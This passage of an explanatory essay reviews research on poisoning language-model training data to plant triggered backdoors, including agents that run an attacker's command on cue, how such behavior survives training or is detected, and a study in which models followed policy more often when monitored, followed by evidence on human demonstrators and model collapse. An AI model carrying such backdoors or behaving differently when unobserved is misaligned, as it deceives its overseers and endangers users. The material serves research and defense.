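In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They measured how much corrupted data an attacker would need to teach a language model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter, and some of the smaller ones got half or twice that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents through the text and ran every combination three times.

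Models of every size learned the behavior from 250 documents, but not from 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model, at its standard amount of data, and 0.00016% for the largest. The effect was similar even though these shares differ by a factor of about 22.

Two further experiments showed the same pattern. In one, the team resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German on cue. They varied the share of corrupted data from 0.1% to 5%, and models that had seen the same number of corrupted examples switched about equally often. In the other, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter chat model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

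An ideal Bayesian learner would also respond to the number of corrupted threads, not their share of the data. Suppose it compares Vera's policy with a bad policy that differs only when a certain phrase appears, and the bad policy starts with 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ times the weight of Vera's. If each corrupted thread is four times as probable under the bad policy, the odds are even after 250 such threads. After only 100, they are still 2³⁰⁰ to 1 in favor of Vera's policy. Both policies predict clean threads without the phrase equally well, so collecting ten times as many of them doesn't change the odds. Only honest threads that contain the phrase count against the bad policy, and the developer doesn't know the phrase.

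Real networks follow this calculation only loosely. Souly and colleagues found that when they packed many corrupted examples into the same training batch, the model needed more of them to learn the bad behaviour. They suggest that the number of separate updates matters, whereas Bayes' rule gives the same result however the examples are batched.

In *SilentCall*, too, success depended on the number of corrupted examples. But when corrupted examples outnumbered clean ones, the model misbehaved even without the trigger. Plenty of clean data can therefore help hide the behavior by teaching the model to misbehave only when the trigger is present.

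The share of corrupted text still matters for a model's overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted larger fractions of the training text and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The loss grew approximately as a power of the corrupted share, so adding clean data reduces this more general damage.

None of this contradicts the theorems on behavior cloning. If an imitator matches Vera except after a phrase that occurs in one thread in a million, its total variation distance from her is at most one in a million. But that bound depends on her correspondents writing as they always have, so it doesn't cover someone who knows the phrase and puts it in every letter.

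### Whether later training removes it

Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. They did not test whether the planted behavior survives the training that turns a language model into an assistant, and they describe earlier evidence on persistence as inconclusive. Hubinger's team had found that larger models were more likely to keep a planted behavior, but had not planted it during pretraining.

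In an October 2026 follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested the whole sequence. They trained models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was corrupted. They then used supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning, all with clean data, to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. The planted behavior was to run an attacker's command in response to a cue, which was either an ordinary detail of the user's request or a rare marker inserted by an outsider. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts.

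| Model size | Ordinary cue | Rare marker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

This measure can be much higher than the rate of misbehaviour per attempt. An agent that misbehaved on 8% of attempts at every prompt would score about 93%, though an attacker may only need to succeed once. Without the cue, the agents ran the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they scored about the same as clean models on ordinary tests.

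The rate for the largest model with the ordinary cue was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The first figure is the most relevant here because the model had learned only by imitating text up to that point.

The experiment doesn't test whether learning the behavior depends on the number of documents showing it or on their share of the training text, because the total amount of text was fixed and the two varied together. It does suggest that the number needed depends on the behavior. The 0.1% share was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500, a single 4-billion-parameter model responded to the rare marker on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% for the model trained with about 500,000. Yet 250 documents had been enough to teach gibberish.

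Clean training seems to work better against a general bias than against a planted command. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes models that came to favor one name over another after pretraining on data that included slanted public comments. After supervised fine-tuning, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, while models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. This trend with model size is the opposite of the one for the planted command. One possible reason is that the bias affects many ordinary answers, so fine-tuning can change it, while clean examples rarely contain a planted cue.

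Specialized methods can remove conditional bad behaviour more effectively than ordinary safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a form of adversarial training that did so in the models tested, even though the defenders didn't know the trigger. It adds that this result does not guarantee that other models are free of such behaviour.

### Finding it

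Detection has improved considerably since 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a Microsoft scanner identified 36 of 41 corrupted models that had a fixed harmful output, without prior knowledge of the trigger or the behavior. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models whose planted behavior was writing insecure code, which varies from case to case.

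Other methods monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. According to the same source, simple classifiers of this kind could detect when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave. They had a more than 99% chance of ranking a random bad case above a random normal one, compared with 50% for guessing. That may not be enough for very rare events. If one letter in a million triggers the behavior and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest, Vera gets about 10,000 false alarms for every real one.

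*LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly in models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. These features did not necessarily control the response, but switching off certain others could suppress it. This method requires triggered prompts to study. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search that starts without them. On two backdoored models released by other researchers, it found phrases related to the trigger that could show an auditor roughly where to look, but none of them set off the behavior.

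### Behavior that nobody planted

Developers also produce conditional behavior by accident. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced several cases to particular parts of the training data for Tülu 3, all of which its developers released. About 250 of the roughly 940,000 examples taught the model to reject false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The finished model also rejected the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when a question had the same form.

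Murray and colleagues then trained models on altered versions of the data. The false denials became less common when they removed some of those examples or added questions of the same form about true inventions. This is what we would expect from the Bayesian comparison, since the added examples pair the cue with the right response. These training runs did not include full reinforcement learning pipelines, so they are some of the best available evidence about imitation. Some other quirks were found in the original Tülu 3, which had gone through reinforcement learning. For example, adding mathematical formatting to a problem made it pretend more often to use software it didn't have, and its accuracy fell.

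These are real departures from the demonstrators' behaviour, since no demonstrator would deny that Franklin invented the lightning rod. But they look like shortcuts and serve no apparent purpose. Murray and colleagues' search method starts from a description of the target failure and tests only single replies, so it would probably miss a policy that waited for a rare opportunity.

Models trained on a mixture of good and bad examples gave a more worrying result. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no harmful answers to a standard set of general questions. When the experimenters reworded the questions to mention the sea or fishing, it gave harmful answers, unrelated to recipes, to some of them. The rate was as high as 8.7% among the three questions the paper highlights.

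The same thing happened with insecure computer code. When a fifth of the training examples contained such code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to general questions 22.3% of the time if the prompt asked for a code-like format, and less than 0.4% of the time otherwise. In a separate test, a model was trained on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of good conduct. Its rate of harmful answers with the code-like format fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without it.

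The bad examples were deliberate, but nobody designed the wider misbehavior or its dependence on context. If a few of the people whose mail trains an assistant are dishonest about invoices, the assistant might become dishonest about other things whenever a letter resembles an invoice. However, Dubiński and colleagues started from finished chat models, so their results don't isolate the effect of imitation.

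Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, searched models that analyze or repair computer code for inputs that would reliably change their answers. They found such "natural backdoors" even in models trained normally on clean data, and traced some of them to accidental correlations, such as a variable name that happened to occur mostly in one category. The effects were weaker than those of planted triggers. Natural backdoors matter for imitation because a model trained on another model's outputs could inherit them. But the researchers found these triggers by deliberately searching for inputs that cause errors, and many models make errors on some inputs without having anything like a hidden plan.

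Reinforcement learning adds a separate source of risk. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues used supervised training to give a model certain values and knowledge about oversight, without showing it how to behave differently when unobserved. In three tasks, the model then followed company policy 1 to 18 percentage points more often when monitored. After reinforcement learning that rewarded good work and compliance, the gap was 43 to 95 points. A model without the added values did not develop the same behavior, so the effect required both kinds of training.

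### Reflexes and plans

The planted cases show that a network can represent a policy that departs from its demonstrator when a rare cue appears, and that such a policy can survive further training. They don't show that a preference for simple policies would lead training to produce such a policy, because the experimenters put the behavior in the data. When Hu and colleagues trained models without the corrupted documents, the models never ran the attacker's command, even when the cue was present. In the gibberish experiment, 100 documents were too few to teach models the behavior. Both results suggest that networks don't learn an arbitrary link between a cue and a bad action unless enough of the training data contains examples of it.

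That is weaker evidence against malign hypotheses than it may seem, because the ones Christiano describes compute when to misbehave and so don't need to store such a link.

The planted policies that researchers have examined most closely also show no sign of such reasoning. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models of up to 24 billion parameters that switch language on cue. They identified the ten attention heads, the components that pass information between words, that respond most to the trigger. Depending on the model, about three to six of these were also among the top ten that normally handle the output language. The planted behavior thus seems to connect a cue to an ability the model already had, rather than to rely on planning.

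To test for a planner, experimenters would need clean demonstrations, a model capable of planning, and a situation that the demonstrations don't cover, in which a planner would gain by acting differently from the human.

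## Studies of how human demonstrators change

Most of the experiments so far used trained models as demonstrators. Unlike people, these models stay the same until retrained. Studies of people who teach robots, write papers or answer surveys bear on three assumptions behind the theorems: that the demonstrator's policy is fixed, that nobody reacts to whether the human or the software acted (fairness), and that the demonstrations come from a human. Few of these studies were designed to test those assumptions, so they often leave the cause of a change uncertain.

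### Correcting a robot instead of steering it

DAgger treats Vera's advice about a situation as the reply she would have written herself. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) compared acting with advising. Ten Berkeley students taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. In one condition, each student gave 60 demonstrations by steering the arm with a game controller. In the other, each student gave 20 demonstrations this way, then watched half-speed videos of 40 attempts by the robot and used a mouse to mark what it should have done. The resulting policies succeeded about 60% of the time after steering alone and 40% after steering and corrections.

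Some of that gap could come from the unusual positions the robot had moved into. To isolate the students' contribution, the researchers had five of them steer five more demonstrations and then try to reproduce their own controls with the mouse. The correlation between the two was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extending the arm, so the steering accounts for about 36% and 5% of the variation in the advice. The students had produced these situations themselves, so unfamiliarity can't explain the difference. But five people is a small sample, and the researchers didn't measure how well two rounds of steering would have agreed.

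This bears on the assumption of a fixed policy, since the demonstrator seems to switch policies whenever someone asks for advice. A learner whose class contains the advising policy can satisfy realizability and still copy the wrong behavior. In the same paper's simulations, where the supervisor was a program that gave perfect advice, corrections helped a learner that could not represent the supervisor but made no difference to one that could. So misspecified learners have the most to gain from corrections, but they depend on people giving good advice.

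Demonstrations also depend on what the demonstrator sees. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), each novice controlled a robot hand through one of three displays. Novices succeeded in 441 of 600 trials when the display emphasized only the thumb and index finger, and in 320 when it showed the hand's real shape. If the display contains cues that the learner never receives, demonstrations that made sense to the operator can appear inconsistent in the learner's data, much as Vera's replies do when software has no access to her diary. A developer who redesigns the display during data collection causes a switch, but knows when it happened and can give the learner the display version as an input.

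### Getting used to the machine

People also improve with practice. In *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), participants shared control of a robotic hand with an autonomous policy. Their average time to finish a set of tasks fell from 306 seconds in the first trial to 251 in the second and 235 in the third. The experimenters varied the order of three versions of the policy, so a better policy in later trials is unlikely to explain the improvement. About 77% of the improvement came between the first two trials, which is too uneven for steady drift and looks more like people settling into a new routine. Discarding the first session might remove most of the change, though three trials can't show whether people stay settled for months.

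Longer projects are harder to interpret because the human and the software change together. In *I3L* (2026), three operators took over when a robot made mistakes hanging up mugs. Each operator supplied 25 episodes per round for three rounds, and the robot's policy improved between rounds. The cumulative share of intervention fell for all three operators, from 16.1% to 11.8%, from 34.6% to 19.9% and from 16.4% to 14.7%.

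If the rounds were equally long, the averages for the last two rounds were about 10%, 13% and 14%, so the operator who had intervened twice as much as the others ended up close to them. This could mean that the operator had learned to trust the robot, that the robot had learned to suit the operator, or both. Researchers could separate these explanations by having operators also correct a frozen copy of the first policy in every round. Until someone does that, falling intervention is weak evidence that an imitator has become safer, because operators would also intervene less if they had come to tolerate its mistakes.

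### Knowing that a machine is learning or predicting

People may also act differently because they know how their behavior will be used. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. They told some participants that their responses would train an AI to make proposals. These participants changed their responses to teach the AI to be fair, even when they could not benefit from its training. The five experiments each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

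The change persisted when the participants played again and knew that nobody would use their responses for training. They seem to have changed their behavior once and not changed it back when the cause disappeared. This counts against the simplest models of performative prediction, in which people respond only to the system currently in use. The change also raises a safety concern, since a record made for training may show how Vera wants her assistant to behave rather than how she behaves. In this experiment the participants shifted toward fairness, which a developer might welcome, but a tired demonstrator could as easily shift toward whatever they think the developer wants.

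*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes a feedback loop between an AI's predictions and people's choices. Over five rounds, 201 people chose between taking one box and taking two, and saw after each round whether an AI had predicted their choice correctly. When the AI always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose because more people chose two. When it always predicted one, its accuracy stayed about level. An observer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the first AI was learning about people, when people were adapting to it.

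There is less evidence on fairness itself. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, suggest that people may change how much they cooperate, trust or confide when they suspect that a partner is a language model, even if no model is involved. They present this effect as likely but do not measure it. A direct test would be to send people identical messages, label half of the messages as written by software, and compare the replies.

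### Scientific writing after ChatGPT

Studies of text can use much larger samples. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, counted words in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict its frequency in 2024, then compared the prediction with the actual frequency. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The words that rose in 2024 were mostly stylistic, whereas nearly all the new words during the pandemic named subjects, such as "remdesivir".

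Groups of these style words appeared in about 13.5 percentage points more abstracts than expected from the trend. Kobak and colleagues conclude that language models processed at least that share of the 2024 abstracts. If the trend is a fair guide to what people would have written without language models, the distribution of 2024 abstracts was at least 0.135 in total variation from the distribution of abstracts people would have written.

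A follow-up by some of the same researchers puts the use of language models far higher. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, studied 1.19 million full papers. Let q be the share of texts containing a marker word and p the share expected without language models. Since a model can't use the word in more than 100% of the texts it edits, the share of edited texts is at least

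(q − p) / (1 − p).

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts against an expected 33%, so models had edited at least 25% of abstracts (0.17/0.67). Sets of words give tighter lower bounds of 68% for abstracts and 89% for full papers. The estimate for full papers was 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. A full paper counts even if models edited only one paragraph, so the figures for full papers don't mean that models wrote most of the text.

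Across the whole literature, this is a slow drift relative to the supply of data. The expected and actual frequencies of "these" moved apart by about half a percentage point a month on average. A learner that retrained monthly on 100,000 abstracts would never be far behind. One that kept predicting the frequency expected without language models would lose about 0.06 nats per abstract on this word alone. Individual authors probably changed more abruptly, on the day they first pasted a draft into a chatbot. The smooth curve could result either from a million people changing slightly or from a growing number changing all at once.

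A simple causal reading is open to doubt because the expected frequency is an extrapolation, which becomes less reliable every year. Word counts also can't distinguish a chatbot's edits from the writing of people who have picked up its vocabulary. Kobak and colleagues guess that the second effect is much smaller and slower. If they are right, the finding is mainly about whether the data come from humans, but otherwise it means that human writers have changed.

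The pattern also appears outside English and outside science. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared news from 2020–2021 with news from 2023–2024. Words that language models overuse became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight, with an average change of +15.1%, against −4.5% for comparable words. The eight declines suggest that local news and fashion still have a considerable effect on word use.

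### From writing to speech

*The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that words associated with chatbots were becoming more common in about 1,000 conference talks, but speakers often prepare those in writing. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) studied podcasts instead, because people can't paste a chatbot's words into a spontaneous conversation. The researchers have since extended their data to April 2026. They used software to select 824,634 episodes of unscripted conversation.

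For each word that ChatGPT favors, the researchers built a comparison from a blend of words it doesn't favor, chosen to match how often the first word was used before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than the comparison predicted, with a 95% interval of 22% to 63%. The effect was only about 9% in a sample of all subjects, and sports podcasts showed a slight decline. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more common. The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the analysis with false, earlier release dates.

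The use of "delve" then fell, and in the last six months of data it was 15% below the comparison in science podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample. Speakers may have started avoiding a word that newspapers had mocked as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models also use it less. "Boast" and "meticulous" stayed common. A learner whose hypothesis treated the early rise as a permanent trend would have ended up further from the truth than one that ignored the rise.

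An experiment by Yakura and colleagues makes the causal claim more credible. They had 496 people play a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time. Only 3% of them had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. Because the researchers assigned the words at random, earlier habits can't explain the difference.

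The experiment also gives a rough estimate of the feedback. Changing the chatbot's word moved people's use of it by about 36 percentage points. If the response were linear and a developer kept retraining the chatbot on these people, each round would pass on 36% of the previous change, and the total effect would level off at about 1.6 times the initial one. A response of that size is well within Perdomo and colleagues' condition for convergence. But the test came minutes after the game and involved words people had little reason to care about. The podcast data also suggest that real responses can reverse, which a fixed percentage can't represent.

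The podcast evidence is uncertain because hosts and guests are not typical speakers, the software that recognizes unscripted speech is about 90% accurate, and ChatGPT may also have influenced the comparison words. Even if the effect is as large as it appears, it concerns vocabulary, and a change in Vera's vocabulary need not change whether she telephones before accepting a new bank account.

### Demonstrations that a model wrote

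A more direct problem is that people hired to supply human answers sometimes get them from a chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize scientific abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model. Language models are unusually well suited to summarizing, so the rate for other tasks could be lower.

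Later estimates vary widely. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of participants had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. Stanford's business school puts the sample at around 800 users of Prolific, a platform popular with academics. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms and flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The samples are small, so the true rates could be anywhere from about 2% to 19% on Prolific and 70% to 93% on Mechanical Turk, but the gap is far too large to be chance. Many of the Mechanical Turk responses came from closely related internet addresses, so a single operation may have produced some of them.

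These figures measure different things. Someone who has used a chatbot in one survey may not use one in the next, and whether a response is flagged depends on what the detector looks for. In a pilot by Rilla and colleagues, 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, which is weak evidence that they used a chatbot. Rilla and colleagues also cite later work by Veselovsky's group in which up to 24% of workers used a model after researchers had asked them not to.

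Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Prolific's own research found chatbots are not yet doing so. The study's participants had high approval ratings, however, and the political scientist Sean Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake and has not let outsiders examine its detection tool. The finding could be right about automated agents that complete whole surveys but provide little evidence about people who paste in an occasional chatbot answer.

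Researchers often can't tell when a response is machine-written. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who collect free text from crowd workers had noticed machine-written responses. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had, which suggests that some of the less experienced researchers had missed them.

Such data needn't violate realizability. If a language model wrote 34% of the threads in a record, the true source is a blend of 66% human and 34% model, which a neural network may be able to represent. The theorems then guarantee a close copy of the blend. Suppose the people would leak a file in one thread in a million and the model in one in 1,000. A perfect imitator of the blend would leak a file in about one thread in 2,900. That is about 340 times the rate of the people, whose caution was the reason for trusting the imitator.

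### Models trained on earlier models

If an imitator's letters are added to its successor's training data, the mix in that data changes with every generation. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) credits Shumailov and colleagues with introducing the idea of model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually get worse.

For example, suppose Vera accepts 90% of invitations, and the first model estimates this rate from 1,000 of her replies. Each later model estimates it from 1,000 replies by the previous model. Each estimate adds a small random error to the earlier ones, so the typical error grows from 0.9 percentage points for the first model to 9.3 for the hundredth. Eventually some model accepts every invitation, or none, and all later models do the same because their training data contains no other reply. A reply that Vera gives once in 1,000 letters has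 a 99.9% chance of eventually disappearing.

Suppose the developer keeps all the old replies, including Vera's, and adds 1,000 new ones each time. The second batch is half of the record, the third is a third, and so on. The variance each batch adds therefore shrinks as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, and the total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the variance of the first model. The typical error stays below 1.3 percentage points in every generation, even though people wrote just 1% of the record by the hundredth.

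Published theorems follow the same division. For data from a normal distribution, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that if each generation's output completely replaces the real data, the expected total variation distance after T generations is at least

1 − exp(−T² · d / (128π · n)),

where d is the effective dimension of the data and n the smallest sample size. With d = 10 and n = 1,000, this bound reaches 0.63 after about 200 generations. Keeping even 1% real data changes the picture. Other researchers had already replied to the collapse result in 2024 by showing that the error can stay bounded if developers keep the real data alongside the accumulated synthetic data, as *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) recounts.

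The dispute continues. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also warns that a small proportion of synthetic data can do damage, but lists accumulating real data as a remedy.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as collapse. One side is satisfied if the error stops growing, while the other wants it to keep shrinking. If a fixed 0.1% of every training set comes from a source that differs from Vera, an imitator with unlimited data learns the blend of the two rather than Vera alone. The remaining distance is at most 0.001, which is trivial for most purposes but large compared with a one-in-a-million risk.

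Averages can also hide which skills get worse. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, training an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on accumulated synthetic data tended to strengthen the school mathematics skills it was already good at and weaken the others. If the same happens with mail, routine replies could improve while a precaution that Vera needs once in 6,900 letters gets worse.

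All the remedies need human data, and Yakura and colleagues argue that human language is no longer independent of the models. Their evidence covers a small set of words, some of which people have since dropped, so it doesn't show that new human text is useless for these remedies. Text from before November 2022 avoids the problem but goes out of date. The mail Vera wrote before she had an assistant, for example, is free of its influence but contains nothing about her new job.
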